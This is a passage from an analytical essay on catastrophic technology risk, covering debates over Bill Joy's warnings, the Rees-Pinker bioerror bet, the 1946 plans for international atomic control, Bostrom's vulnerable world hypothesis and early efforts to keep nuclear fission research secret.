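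This argument is convincing for nanomachines, which also face the limits of heat and materials that Freitas calculated. It is less convincing for diseases, because the environment of a human virus is the human body. People can change their habits and take vaccines, but they can't remove the environment the virus needs.

One of their examples shows how much depends on timing. *Caulerpa taxifolia*, a tropical seaweed popular in aquariums, was then spreading off the coasts of France and California. Californian biologists found it in 2000, covered the patches with tarpaulins and injected chlorine underneath, and by 2006 officials had declared it eradicated. In the Mediterranean, a diver had noticed about a square metre of it below the Monaco aquarium in 1984. Scientists and officials argued about whether it mattered, and by 2000 it had spread across thousands of hectares, far too large an area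 to cover with tarpaulins.

A replicator can outpace an organised response, which takes time to begin. If something doubles every *d* days and the response begins after *T* days, there will be 2^(*T*/*d*) times as much of it by then. Something that doubles every year grows thirty-two-fold during a five-year delay. If it doubled every month instead, it would grow by a factor of about a billion billion, unless it ran out of food or space first.

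The institutions that Brown and Duguid admire took much longer than five years to develop. They cite the political scientist Robert Putnam on the wave of American laws and associations, from antitrust legislation to the Audubon Society, that followed decades of industrial upheaval. They also cite the agencies that grew up around nuclear power and weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, twenty-three years after Hiroshima, a delay the world could survive because nuclear weapons don't replicate themselves.

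They would answer that some of the necessary institutions already exist. Laboratories both compete and cooperate, they wrote, so people constantly watch each other's work, which makes a release less likely and easier to trace. That claim was tested in the autumn of 2001, when somebody posted letters containing anthrax and killed five Americans. The FBI eventually concluded that the culprit was a man who worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory and who killed himself in 2008, before any trial. If the FBI was right, his colleagues' scrutiny didn't stop him, and tracing the letters to him took about seven years.

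Brown and Duguid also thought that nature limits dangerous viruses. They wrote that the first lesson for a new virus is "Don't be too efficient", because a virus that kills its host destroys the place where it reproduces.

This is partly true. The number of people a patient infects is roughly the number infected per day multiplied by the number of days the patient is infectious. Death shortens that period, but this makes little difference if most of the infections have already happened. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, yet it circulated for many centuries. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but usually takes around ten years, so it has plenty of time to spread.

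Even a virus that died out within a year could kill millions of people first. Some viruses become milder as they spread, but not always by much. The myxoma virus that Australia released against rabbits in 1950 at first killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Milder strains took over within a few years, but they still killed most infected rabbits.

Rees also objects that experiments in 2011 defied the usual trade-off by making H5N1 bird flu both more virulent and more transmissible. This overstates the findings, since none of the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air died in the Dutch team's published results. The older examples are enough to show that the trade-off is a tendency with large exceptions. It also applies only to parasites, whereas a seaweed can smother its neighbours without harming its own chances.

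Brown and Duguid argued mainly that these technologies would not destroy humanity, which is a fairly easy claim to defend. They accepted that people might use the technologies to do terrible damage, so someone who worries about a disease that kills fifty million people, rather than about extinction, will find little comfort in their essay.

They also worried about overreaction. Malthus's arithmetic had supplied a justification for the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century England, and they quote the economist Amartya Sen's judgement that the Malthusian view of food and population "has much blood on its hands". They feared that exaggerating the new dangers would make civil liberties look like a luxury. This is a fair criticism of several proposals from the people they were answering. Joy wanted inspections of computer networks as well as laboratories, and Freitas described microscopic monitors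 inside every living person.

But a danger may be as serious as claimed even if the remedy does harm. Governments may also impose the harshest measures after a disaster they failed to prevent. Rees and Pinker, who disagree about much else, both thought that proof of a laboratory origin for Covid-19 might lead to crippling and overbroad regulation.

### Bringsjord's attack on the robot argument

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, said in a 2008 article that nothing in Joy's reasoning about AI and robots shows that the future will be dark, though he granted that it may be. He thought people should fear what other people might do with robots rather than the robots themselves.

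Joy took seriously the idea, which he found in Kurzweil, Moravec and Hillis, that people might move themselves into machines. Bringsjord objects that this relies on an unstated assumption that a person is a kind of software that can run on one body or another. He thinks the assumption is false, and asks how many of its supporters would really agree to have themselves downloaded. His objection counts against the essay's scenario in which people become robots, but not against the more worrying one in which machines compete with people, because that scenario needs no theory of what a person is.

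He also called the passage from Kaczynski fallacious. It is certainly fallacious as a proof, because nothing forces people to hand over one decision after another. But Joy needed to show only that they might, and could have replied that a likely drift into dependence is bad enough.

Bringsjord proposed that engineers write an ethical code in formal logic and build robots that act only when they can prove the code permits the action. This answers the claim that nobody could guarantee a robot's behaviour. But the guarantee depends on the quality of the code and of the robot's information about its surroundings. A malicious owner could also leave the code out, which is what Bringsjord feared most. The approach suits programs whose reasoning someone has written down, but the most capable AI systems of 2026 get their abilities from training, and no one can yet produce such a proof about them.

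In a footnote he added an argument against the view that minds are computers. If they were, he reasoned, fifty years of serious worldwide effort, counting from 1950, should have been enough to produce a machine with human abilities, yet no machine could even converse like a sharp toddler. He said that his case against Joy did not depend on this argument. Machines that converse far better than a toddler appeared in the early 2020s, a little over seventy years after 1950.

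### The forecasts in late 2026

Judging these forecasts takes some care because a warning can prevent what it predicts. Brown and Duguid claimed, with little evidence, that Malthus and Wells were self-unfulfilling prophets who helped prevent the futures they described. Wells's 1921 preface shows that he thought hardly anyone had learned the lesson. Brown and Duguid also cited the Y2K bug, a fault in how older programs stored dates, as a problem averted by planned action, while Pinker counted it among the doomsday predictions that turned out to be false.

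Errors of timing also have different implications from errors of mechanism. A danger may still be coming if a forecaster was right about how it would happen but expected it too soon. If the forecaster was wrong about the mechanism, the danger may never come, or may come in a form nobody prepared for.

| Forecast | Who made it | Result by late 2026 | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough to molecular assemblers likely within 20 years | Joy | It has not happened | Timing, and possibly mechanism |
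| Computers a million times as powerful by 2030 | Joy | Somewhat behind schedule | Mechanism, but the trend was about right |
| Intelligent robots possible by 2030 | Joy | Not due yet, with software far ahead of robot bodies | Too early to tell |
| Useful nanomachines probably decades away | Brown and Duguid | Correct so far | None |
| Common sense beyond robots for a long time, and machines about as far as ever from a five-year-old's learning and language | Brown and Duguid | Wrong about language, partly right about learning | Mechanism |
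| No possibility that robots will eventually displace people | Roboticists at a conference in 2000 | It had no deadline | Overconfidence |

Joy's forecast about assemblers was off by at least six years. No government banned them, and no protest movement stopped them. Governments spent heavily on what they called nanotechnology, but most of the money went to materials, electronics and medicine. Brown and Duguid had said that nobody could describe a detailed route from simulations to working devices, and nobody can yet. They were right about the result, but the obstacle was technical, so the result doesn't support their theory that society limits technology. Nobody has settled whether Drexler's machines could work, so it is unclear whether Joy was wrong only about the date or also about whether assemblers are possible.

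Joy's forecast that computers would become a million times as powerful in thirty years did better. That is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months, so computers should now be about 165,000 times as powerful as in 2000. A good personal computer of that year could do a few billion calculations a second at best, and the fastest graphics cards for home use now do about 100 trillion, tens of thousands of times as many. The gains came from silicon chips that do thousands of calculations at once, whereas Joy expected them to come from single molecules replacing silicon transistors.

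Brown and Duguid's worst mistake was about language. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. This looked sensible for nearly two decades, but by late 2026 ordinary chatbots can discuss almost any subject, write working programs and explain a joke better than any five-year-old can.

The reasoning behind the forecast has not held up either. Brown and Duguid thought people learn to speak and reason by living among other people, so a machine with no social life would be permanently handicapped. Large language models, however, learned mostly by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text. A defender could fairly reply that this text is a record of social life, so the models got their social education second-hand. Even on that account, a machine can learn to use language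 well without first singing in a choir or surviving a committee meeting, two of the tests Brown and Duguid proposed.

They were closer to the truth about learning. A child learns to talk from perhaps tens of millions of words, while a large language model trains on trillions. Robot bodies have also improved more slowly than software. In 2000 MIT News described humanoid robots that could not tell a vacuum cleaner from an ironing board and lacked the dexterity of a one-year-old. A phone can now tell the two apart, but getting robots to handle unfamiliar objects around a house has proved much harder.

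Others on the sceptical side made the same mistake. The Extropy Institute's reply to Joy said that AI seemed to move further away with every step forward. This was a reasonable view in 2000, after decades of broken promises, but a field's past failures are weak evidence of what will happen once someone finds a method that works.

The timing matters for Brown and Duguid's larger argument because social limits take time to form. If machines with fluent language had been another fifty years away, governments and professions could have worked out rules gradually. An error in timing therefore weakens their argument more than Joy's, because he could be twenty years early and still have given a useful warning.

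According to Brown and Duguid, experts at the Humanoids 2000 conference at MIT rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" on a scale from zero to five. Their collective answer was zero, which is very confident given that the question had no time limit.

The answer of zero may also be less reassuring than it sounds. MIT News' *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their creations' future* (2000) reports that Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, gave the opening talk. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) explained why robots would never take over from people. He expected that by the time robots were clever enough, people would have become partly machine themselves, leaving no purely human population to replace. Nobody knows how many of the experts agreed with him, but someone who held this view could honestly answer zero and still expect much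 of what Joy feared.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

None of these forecasts covers a biological disaster, the strongest part of Joy's case. Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, had been writing about that danger since 2002, and he offered a bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker took the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings to go to charity. Rees says he fervently hoped to lose.

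Pinker argued that very few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous disease. He also thought that any extreme event that had never happened before was unlikely. Rees replied that rare disasters account for most of the total risk, so a long run of good years can be misleading. A single bet can't settle the disagreement, because even if the chance of such an event were 2 per cent a year, eighteen years would pass without one about 70 per cent of the time, and few people would call a 2 per cent annual risk acceptable.

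Covid-19 then killed and hospitalised far more than a million people. The terms of the bet, quoted in Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other*, define a bioerror as an accident with the same effect as a terror attack, and they exclude natural pandemics. So Rees wins if the pandemic began with a research accident, and Pinker wins if the virus passed to people from animals in some ordinary way.

When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured a natural origin for Covid-19, which would have made Pinker the winner. But the two men immediately agreed to wait for better evidence, and that June they wrote that the bet might never be settled. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, thinks Rees deserves to win but expected that he would have to pay.

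The evidence was still in dispute at the end of 2026. *The Lab-Leak Memos* (Hart, 2026) quotes a US intelligence memo from January 2025, which records that the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in thinking a research-related incident more likely than natural contact with an animal. The CIA and the Department of Energy had low confidence in this judgement, and the FBI had moderate confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still thought natural contact more likely. Hart is a partisan for the laboratory theory, but the memo supports neither side strongly.

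Other sources are more certain than the memo. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as fact, which shows the administration's position but little about the virus. Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, calculates odds that strongly favour a research origin, based partly on the city where the outbreak began and two features of the virus's genetic sequence. He calls the estimate crude, and anyone who weighs those facts differently will get different odds. By contrast, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026), an opinion column from December, argues that support for a natural origin has kept growing and that no scientific evidence of a leak has emerged.

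A win for Rees would support only part of Joy's argument. The people responsible would be professional scientists working with colleagues at an established institute, not the lone fanatic whom Joy and Rees both feared most. It would not weaken Pinker's doubts about how many lone fanatics could succeed. It would be harder for Brown and Duguid to explain, because they had relied on laboratories to watch one another.

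## The case for international control

Several of the physicists who built the atomic bomb thought that neither secrecy nor a ban on research would protect anyone for long. They expected other countries to learn whatever the United States had learned, so they wanted an international body to govern what people did with the knowledge. The resulting plan would have controlled the mines and factories and left most of physics open to anyone, though Joy described it as a form of relinquishment.

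### A lead of a few years

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Roosevelt listened sympathetically, Churchill angrily refused, and in September the two leaders rejected the idea together. Meanwhile, scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago were trying to convince policymakers that nobody could keep the underlying ideas secret. They thought that many nations, and even private groups, could make bombs if they got the plutonium or enriched uranium.

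In June 1945, about five weeks before the first test, seven of the Chicago scientists argued in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. British scientists already knew most of what the Americans knew, apart from some engineering processes. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps even if Washington tried to hide everything. After the war, the project's scientists would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems.

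The Franck Report argued that the United States probably could not buy up the world's uranium, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some of its own. It also argued that a bigger stockpile would not make Americans safe, because a weaker enemy that expected to lose an arms race might strike first, perhaps with bombs already hidden in American cities.

The group guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. This was a good forecast of the Soviet test in 1949, although the group did not mention spies.

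The group thought the only effective alternative to a treaty was to scatter the country's cities and industry. They suggested two kinds of treaty. Under the first, an international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country had enough for bombs, which would also rule out nuclear power. Under the second, the board could let countries produce as much as they liked and keep track of every pound of uranium, which would require more trust.

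The Franck Report opposed bombing Japan without warning, partly because other countries would then find it hard to trust American promises about the weapon. It proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of scientists that included Oppenheimer replied within days that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

### Why inspection would fail

Early in 1946 the State Department asked Oppenheimer and four other consultants to work out how international control could operate. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, takes its name from Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. They started with the usual suggestion, a treaty that outlawed the bomb and sent inspectors to enforce it, and unanimously decided that it would fail. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

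1. Peaceful and military atomic work are nearly identical for most of the way, so an inspector at a lawful plant has to work out what its owner intends.
2. This takes a lot of inspectors. One estimate was 300 for a single uranium plant, and they would have to check on people as well as instruments.
3. The inspectors must know as much as the people they inspect, because nobody can look for a process he has never heard of.
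4. People that able won't want a job that consists of looking for evidence of bad faith.
5. Each country will suspect its rivals of cheating, and that suspicion gives it a reason to cheat too.

Joy wanted worldwide inspection of commercial laboratories, which he thought would be harder than inspecting nuclear work. But the consultants expected inspection alone to fail even for nuclear work, which casts doubt on his proposal.

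Early sceptics of international inspection were probably too pessimistic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has inspected civilian nuclear plants for decades, and most of the countries it inspects have never built a bomb. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea expelled its inspectors before testing a bomb in 2006.

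### Owning the mines and reactors

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that nations hand over all dangerous atomic work to a new Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries, separation plants and large reactors. It would also study atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know about any new danger. Countries and companies could run small research reactors, and later power stations, with fuel leased from the Authority.

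International ownership makes cheating easier to spot. If anyone may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to track how the ore is used. If only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is illegal, whatever its owner intends. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called the opening of such a mine a "red light". It also predicted that the Authority would attract better scientists than a police force could, because its staff would be developing a new industry.

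The Authority would spread its plants over many countries. A government could still seize the ones on its territory, but everyone would see it happen, and other countries could respond by using the plants on theirs.

The plan assumed that the whole effort from mine to bomb was too large to hide, and that the Authority could "denature" the fuel it leased so that nobody could use it in a weapon. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing fuel in this way is not technically possible, so the licensed reactors would have been more dangerous than the consultants thought.

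The assumption about size has held up better, but it doesn't apply to engineered diseases, which need no equivalent of a uranium mine. An agency that wanted a "red light" for biology would have to find some other scarce input, such as made-to-order DNA.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier, represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for countries that broke the rules. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal.

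| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous work | An international authority, including all uranium mines | An international authority, with the arrangements for mines left open | Nations |
| What happens to cheats | Other countries get a clear warning and decide how to respond | Set penalties, with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto stays |
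| When the United States gives up its bombs | In stages, on a schedule to be negotiated | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

On 31 December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposal, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Other governments took the abstentions as a veto. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

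One explanation for the plan's failure is that it was promising until Baruch attacked the veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called his clause "unrealistic". But Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably made no practical difference, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which the other powers could make without a Security Council vote.

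Others blame Soviet secrecy. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, an early analysis, describes the exclusion of foreign observers as one of the Soviet Union's most important defences, and its Security Council veto as a comfort against a usually hostile majority. Any plan that sent foreign geologists across Soviet territory would have threatened this secrecy, with or without Baruch's changes.

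A third explanation is that the plan favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs and could withdraw later without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" and count it among Baruch's changes. Baruch did make the imbalance more obvious, but it was already there in the original plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, and it reassured American readers that the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down halfway.

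It is also possible that neither government wanted an agreement by then. Zaidi and Dafoe say that by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda, and that any one of several causes was enough to make the talks fail. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

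This last explanation fits the evidence best, but the imbalance would have been a problem even for sincere negotiators. Gromyko's schedule left the United States exposed if the Soviet Union cheated, and Baruch's left the Soviet Union exposed if the United States stopped halfway. Each side would have had to trust the other during the transition, and there was very little trust between them.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

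The 1946 plans were meant to control states. Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" of 2019 extends the argument for control to individuals. He pictures inventions as balls that people draw from an urn and can't put back. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People haven't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom credits more to luck than to caution.

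Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people. The default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require every country to cooperate. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

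Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough. Szilard's imaginary home-made bomb belongs here.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** Powerful states are able to devastate the world and have strong reasons to do it, usually because whoever attacks first wins. The Chicago scientists feared something like this in 1945.
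- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** Nobody does much harm alone, but a great many people each have a reason to do a little, and the total is disastrous.
- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology has a hidden danger, and people set it off by accident. The Manhattan Project's worry about setting fire to the atmosphere would have been a case if the physicists had been wrong.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom considers four remedies. The world could restrict technological development, ensure that nobody has dangerous motives, or establish either extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance. He expects little from the first two as general solutions. Governments can delay particular technologies, but stopping all development would require great sacrifices and be nearly impossible. Education or better mental health care might reduce the number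 of people who want mass destruction, but if there are many of them, halving the number won't help much.

Preventive policing means stopping people before they act. In Bostrom's most extreme version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings and alerts an officer when somebody seems to be making a weapon. This would deal with Type 1, but it would not stop two governments from attacking each other, so Type 2a needs global governance. Preventive policing needs global governance too, because one country that refused to take part could shelter the people other countries were trying to stop.

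### A million people with the means

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of people matters so much. Suppose a million people can each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. (These numbers are only an illustration.) If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

where N is the number of people and p is the yearly chance for each. Here Np is 1, so the yearly risk is about 63 per cent, even though 999,999 people in a million can be expected to behave well.

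The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A million people, one chance in a million each | 63% | More than 99.99% |
| Ten million people | More than 99.99% | Practically certain |
| A thousand people | 0.1% | 1% |
| One chance in ten million each | 9.5% | 63% |
| Only one attempt in ten works | 9.5% | 63% |
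| Police stop 99 per cent of attempts | 1% | 9.5% |
| Police stop 99 per cent, but 5 per cent of the people live where nobody polices them | 5.8% | 45% |

Good policing only delays the problem if the ability remains widespread. Even if the police stop 99 per cent of attempts, the risk over a century is again 63 per cent. The gap in coverage in the last row is worse, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the one person in twenty whom nobody watches.

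Nobody has measured p. Worldwide, murderers kill about 60 people in every million each year. If the million people were typical and most murderers killed one victim, one chance in a million would mean that about one killer in sixty used the opportunity to cause a catastrophe. That seems too high, since most murderers have a particular victim in mind and people with advanced technical training may be less violent than average. But the figure leaves out accidents, which could easily be more common than deliberate catastrophes.

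The assumption of independence also matters. A group of ten people who would act only together counts as one actor. Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody in the million would ever act, and a 10 per cent chance that each person's yearly risk of acting is ten in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the risk that someone acts in the first year is 10 per cent instead of 63.

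In that example, a single quiet year would almost rule out the dangerous case, but only if a million people already had the ability. As far as anyone knows, far fewer people can cause a catastrophe today, so the quiet years so far provide very little evidence about p.

### Tyranny, false alarms and unknown odds

A system that could stop any determined person on Earth could also stop a protest or an opposition party. If it covered the whole world, dissidents would have nowhere to go, and a bad government might last indefinitely. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* similarly warned that policing research would lead to "Gestapo, inquisitions, wars".

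Bostrom accepts that worldwide surveillance could produce a lasting tyranny. He claims only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for surveillance and global governance, to be weighed against the reasons on the other side. To limit abuse, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate, and letting officials see only what they need. This would help as long as the bodies stayed independent, but a government that could police everyone might also be able to choose their members.

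He also discusses preparing such a system in advance and switching it on only if a black ball appears, but recognises the danger that somebody will switch it on for another reason.

False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Suppose software catches 99 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one person in a population of a million is dangerous, the software will flag about 10,000 harmless people along with him. A defender of surveillance can reply that an alarm should lead to a closer look, not to prison. A second, independent check of equal accuracy would reduce the number of harmless people flagged to about 100, and the two checks together would still catch a dangerous person 98 per cent of the time. That might be tolerable if the closer look is brief and courts can punish abuse, but it would still require watching all million people.

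The probabilities are the hardest part of Bostrom's argument to defend. He has no direct evidence that the urn contains a black ball, though nobody can be confident that it doesn't. Worldwide surveillance might also come under the control of people who would abuse it. Suppose somebody puts the chance of devastation this century at 10 per cent and the chance of lasting tyranny under Bostrom's system at 20 per cent. Even if the system were certain to prevent devastation, they should want it only if they thought devastation more than twice as bad as tyranny.

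The table points to the less drastic policy of limiting how many people have the means. Cutting that number from a million to a thousand lowers the yearly risk more than policing that stops 99 per cent of attempts, and most people's lives would stay private. This is closer to the approach of 1946, which restricted uranium and reactors, but it depends on finding something scarce to restrict.

### Disputed lessons from 1946

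Researchers have recently gone back to 1946 for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Several treat 1946 as evidence that governments will seriously consider radical proposals when a new technology frightens them. The works disagree about much else, including whether wartime secrecy helped and whether governments could control advanced computer chips as the Authority would have controlled uranium.

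One dispute is about fairness. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues blame the failure of the Baruch Plan on the Soviet belief that it would lock in American dominance. They conclude that countries behind in AI will reject a plan that keeps them behind. But if Zaidi and Dafoe are right that several causes could each have defeated the plan alone, a fairer plan would have failed in 1946 too. Fairness may still be necessary, but the Baruch Plan's failure is poor evidence that it would be enough.

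Researchers also disagree about whether conditions in 1946 were unusually good for international control. Several of the works Hatz reviews say that Hiroshima gave governments a shared understanding of the danger, and that nothing comparable has happened with AI. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the destruction of two cities made the danger easier to grasp, but they think the United States and the Soviet Union had more sharply opposed interests and knew less about each other than the great powers did in 2021.

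The disagreement about timing matters most in practice. Bohr and the Chicago scientists wanted an agreement before an arms race began. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. If they are right, an early warning may achieve little until rivals feel equally threatened.

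Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the 1946 negotiations over the Baruch Plan are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend studying how the people involved formed their beliefs and made decisions, instead of treating the outcome as the main evidence. The plan's failure is therefore only weak evidence that international control cannot work, and no other negotiation has tested such an ambitious plan for such a dangerous weapon.

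## Can a discovery be kept secret?

Joy thought nobody could take back an idea, and the Chicago scientists of 1945 expected American secrecy to last only a few years. Yet in 2005 Joy and Kurzweil said that researchers should not have published the genome of a deadly virus, which makes sense only if withholding information can help. Physicists, governments and journal editors have all tried to keep discoveries secret. Some secrets lasted a month, and at least one lasted throughout the Second World War.

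### Szilard's patent

Szilard first tried to control the chain reaction with a patent. He applied for it in Britain in 1934 and later assigned it to the Admiralty so that nobody would publish it. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard warned officials of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other.

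Leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the reactions Szilard had in mind would not work. They also suspected him of wanting money from his patents, and they disliked secrecy in science on principle. Szilard had expected resistance, and wrote that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". Joy's proposal to give up research before anyone had proved the danger had the same problem of seeming premature.

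By December 1938 Szilard had lost faith in the idea himself, and he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus, and he cabled the Admiralty to keep the patent.

Nobody could hide nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, because the German chemists who discovered it had published their results. Some people tried anyway. John Dunning's group at Columbia University confirmed fission on 25 January 1939, and two days later he wrote in his laboratory notebook that the group had agreed to keep it "rigorously quiet" (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). But Otto Frisch had done a similar experiment in Copenhagen about twelve days before Dunning, and Bohr and Fermi had announced the German discovery at a Washington conference the day before Dunning wrote his note. A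 newspaper had the story on its front page the day after he wrote it.

A more limited secret was still possible. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if each split releases enough new neutrons to cause more than one further split, the reaction grows exponentially. Nobody yet knew how many neutrons each split released, and Szilard wanted to keep the answer from Germany.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, replied "Nuts!" In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls going with their colleague Isidor Rabi to ask Fermi why. Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the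 worst and taking precautions.

### Why Joliot published

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote a tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot, who led the strongest French group. He said he was writing only to help Joliot understand a cable he might have to send in some weeks. He mentioned bombs and said that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing, though they had not decided anything.

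Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and said nothing about secrecy. The French waited for Szilard's cable, which didn't come, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into Prague. Szilard and Edward Teller, another refugee from Hungary, then argued with Fermi about whether to publish. Fermi hated secrecy but accepted the majority's wish, and the journal held the papers. When the French article appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, which mattered most.

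On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled the French on Szilard's behalf with a worked-out plan:

1. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that each discovery had a date and its authors would get the credit.
2. The journals would delay printing them until everyone was sure they were harmless.
3. Meanwhile, authors would send copies to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

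Two prominent British physicists promised to support the plan, and American laboratories began to join. Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission was likely to produce a devastating explosion, and he thought military experts would learn any important result anyway. He still agreed to the plan and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing.

Joliot refused in early April. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science, and his team needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when the only people they knew were promoting it were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory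 had announced the French result, so the secret seemed to be leaking in America.

Joliot wrote to Szilard later that month that he agreed with the principle, but a pact would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question. The objection was reasonable, but his own decision to publish made such a pact impossible.

George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided to release the American papers too. Szilard thought Pegram had relied on a misunderstanding. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that they had spread widely, but Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

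On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Germany, two groups of scientists independently wrote to the authorities about it. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government.

Weart's view that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" seems generous. A Leningrad team measured the neutrons independently that spring, and German physicists could have done so too. The plan also relied on sending manuscripts to Paris and Copenhagen, and German troops occupied both cities within fifteen months. A French agreement might have gained several months, but probably not years.

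### The censorship of 1940

Szilard kept trying, and in February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how a reactor might work. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof. When he asked the American government to organise secrecy, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes these early efforts largely to a small group of foreign-born physicists. He thought their American-born colleagues were so unused to military applications that they hardly realised what needed to be done.

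That spring Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard, and Fermi kept quiet.

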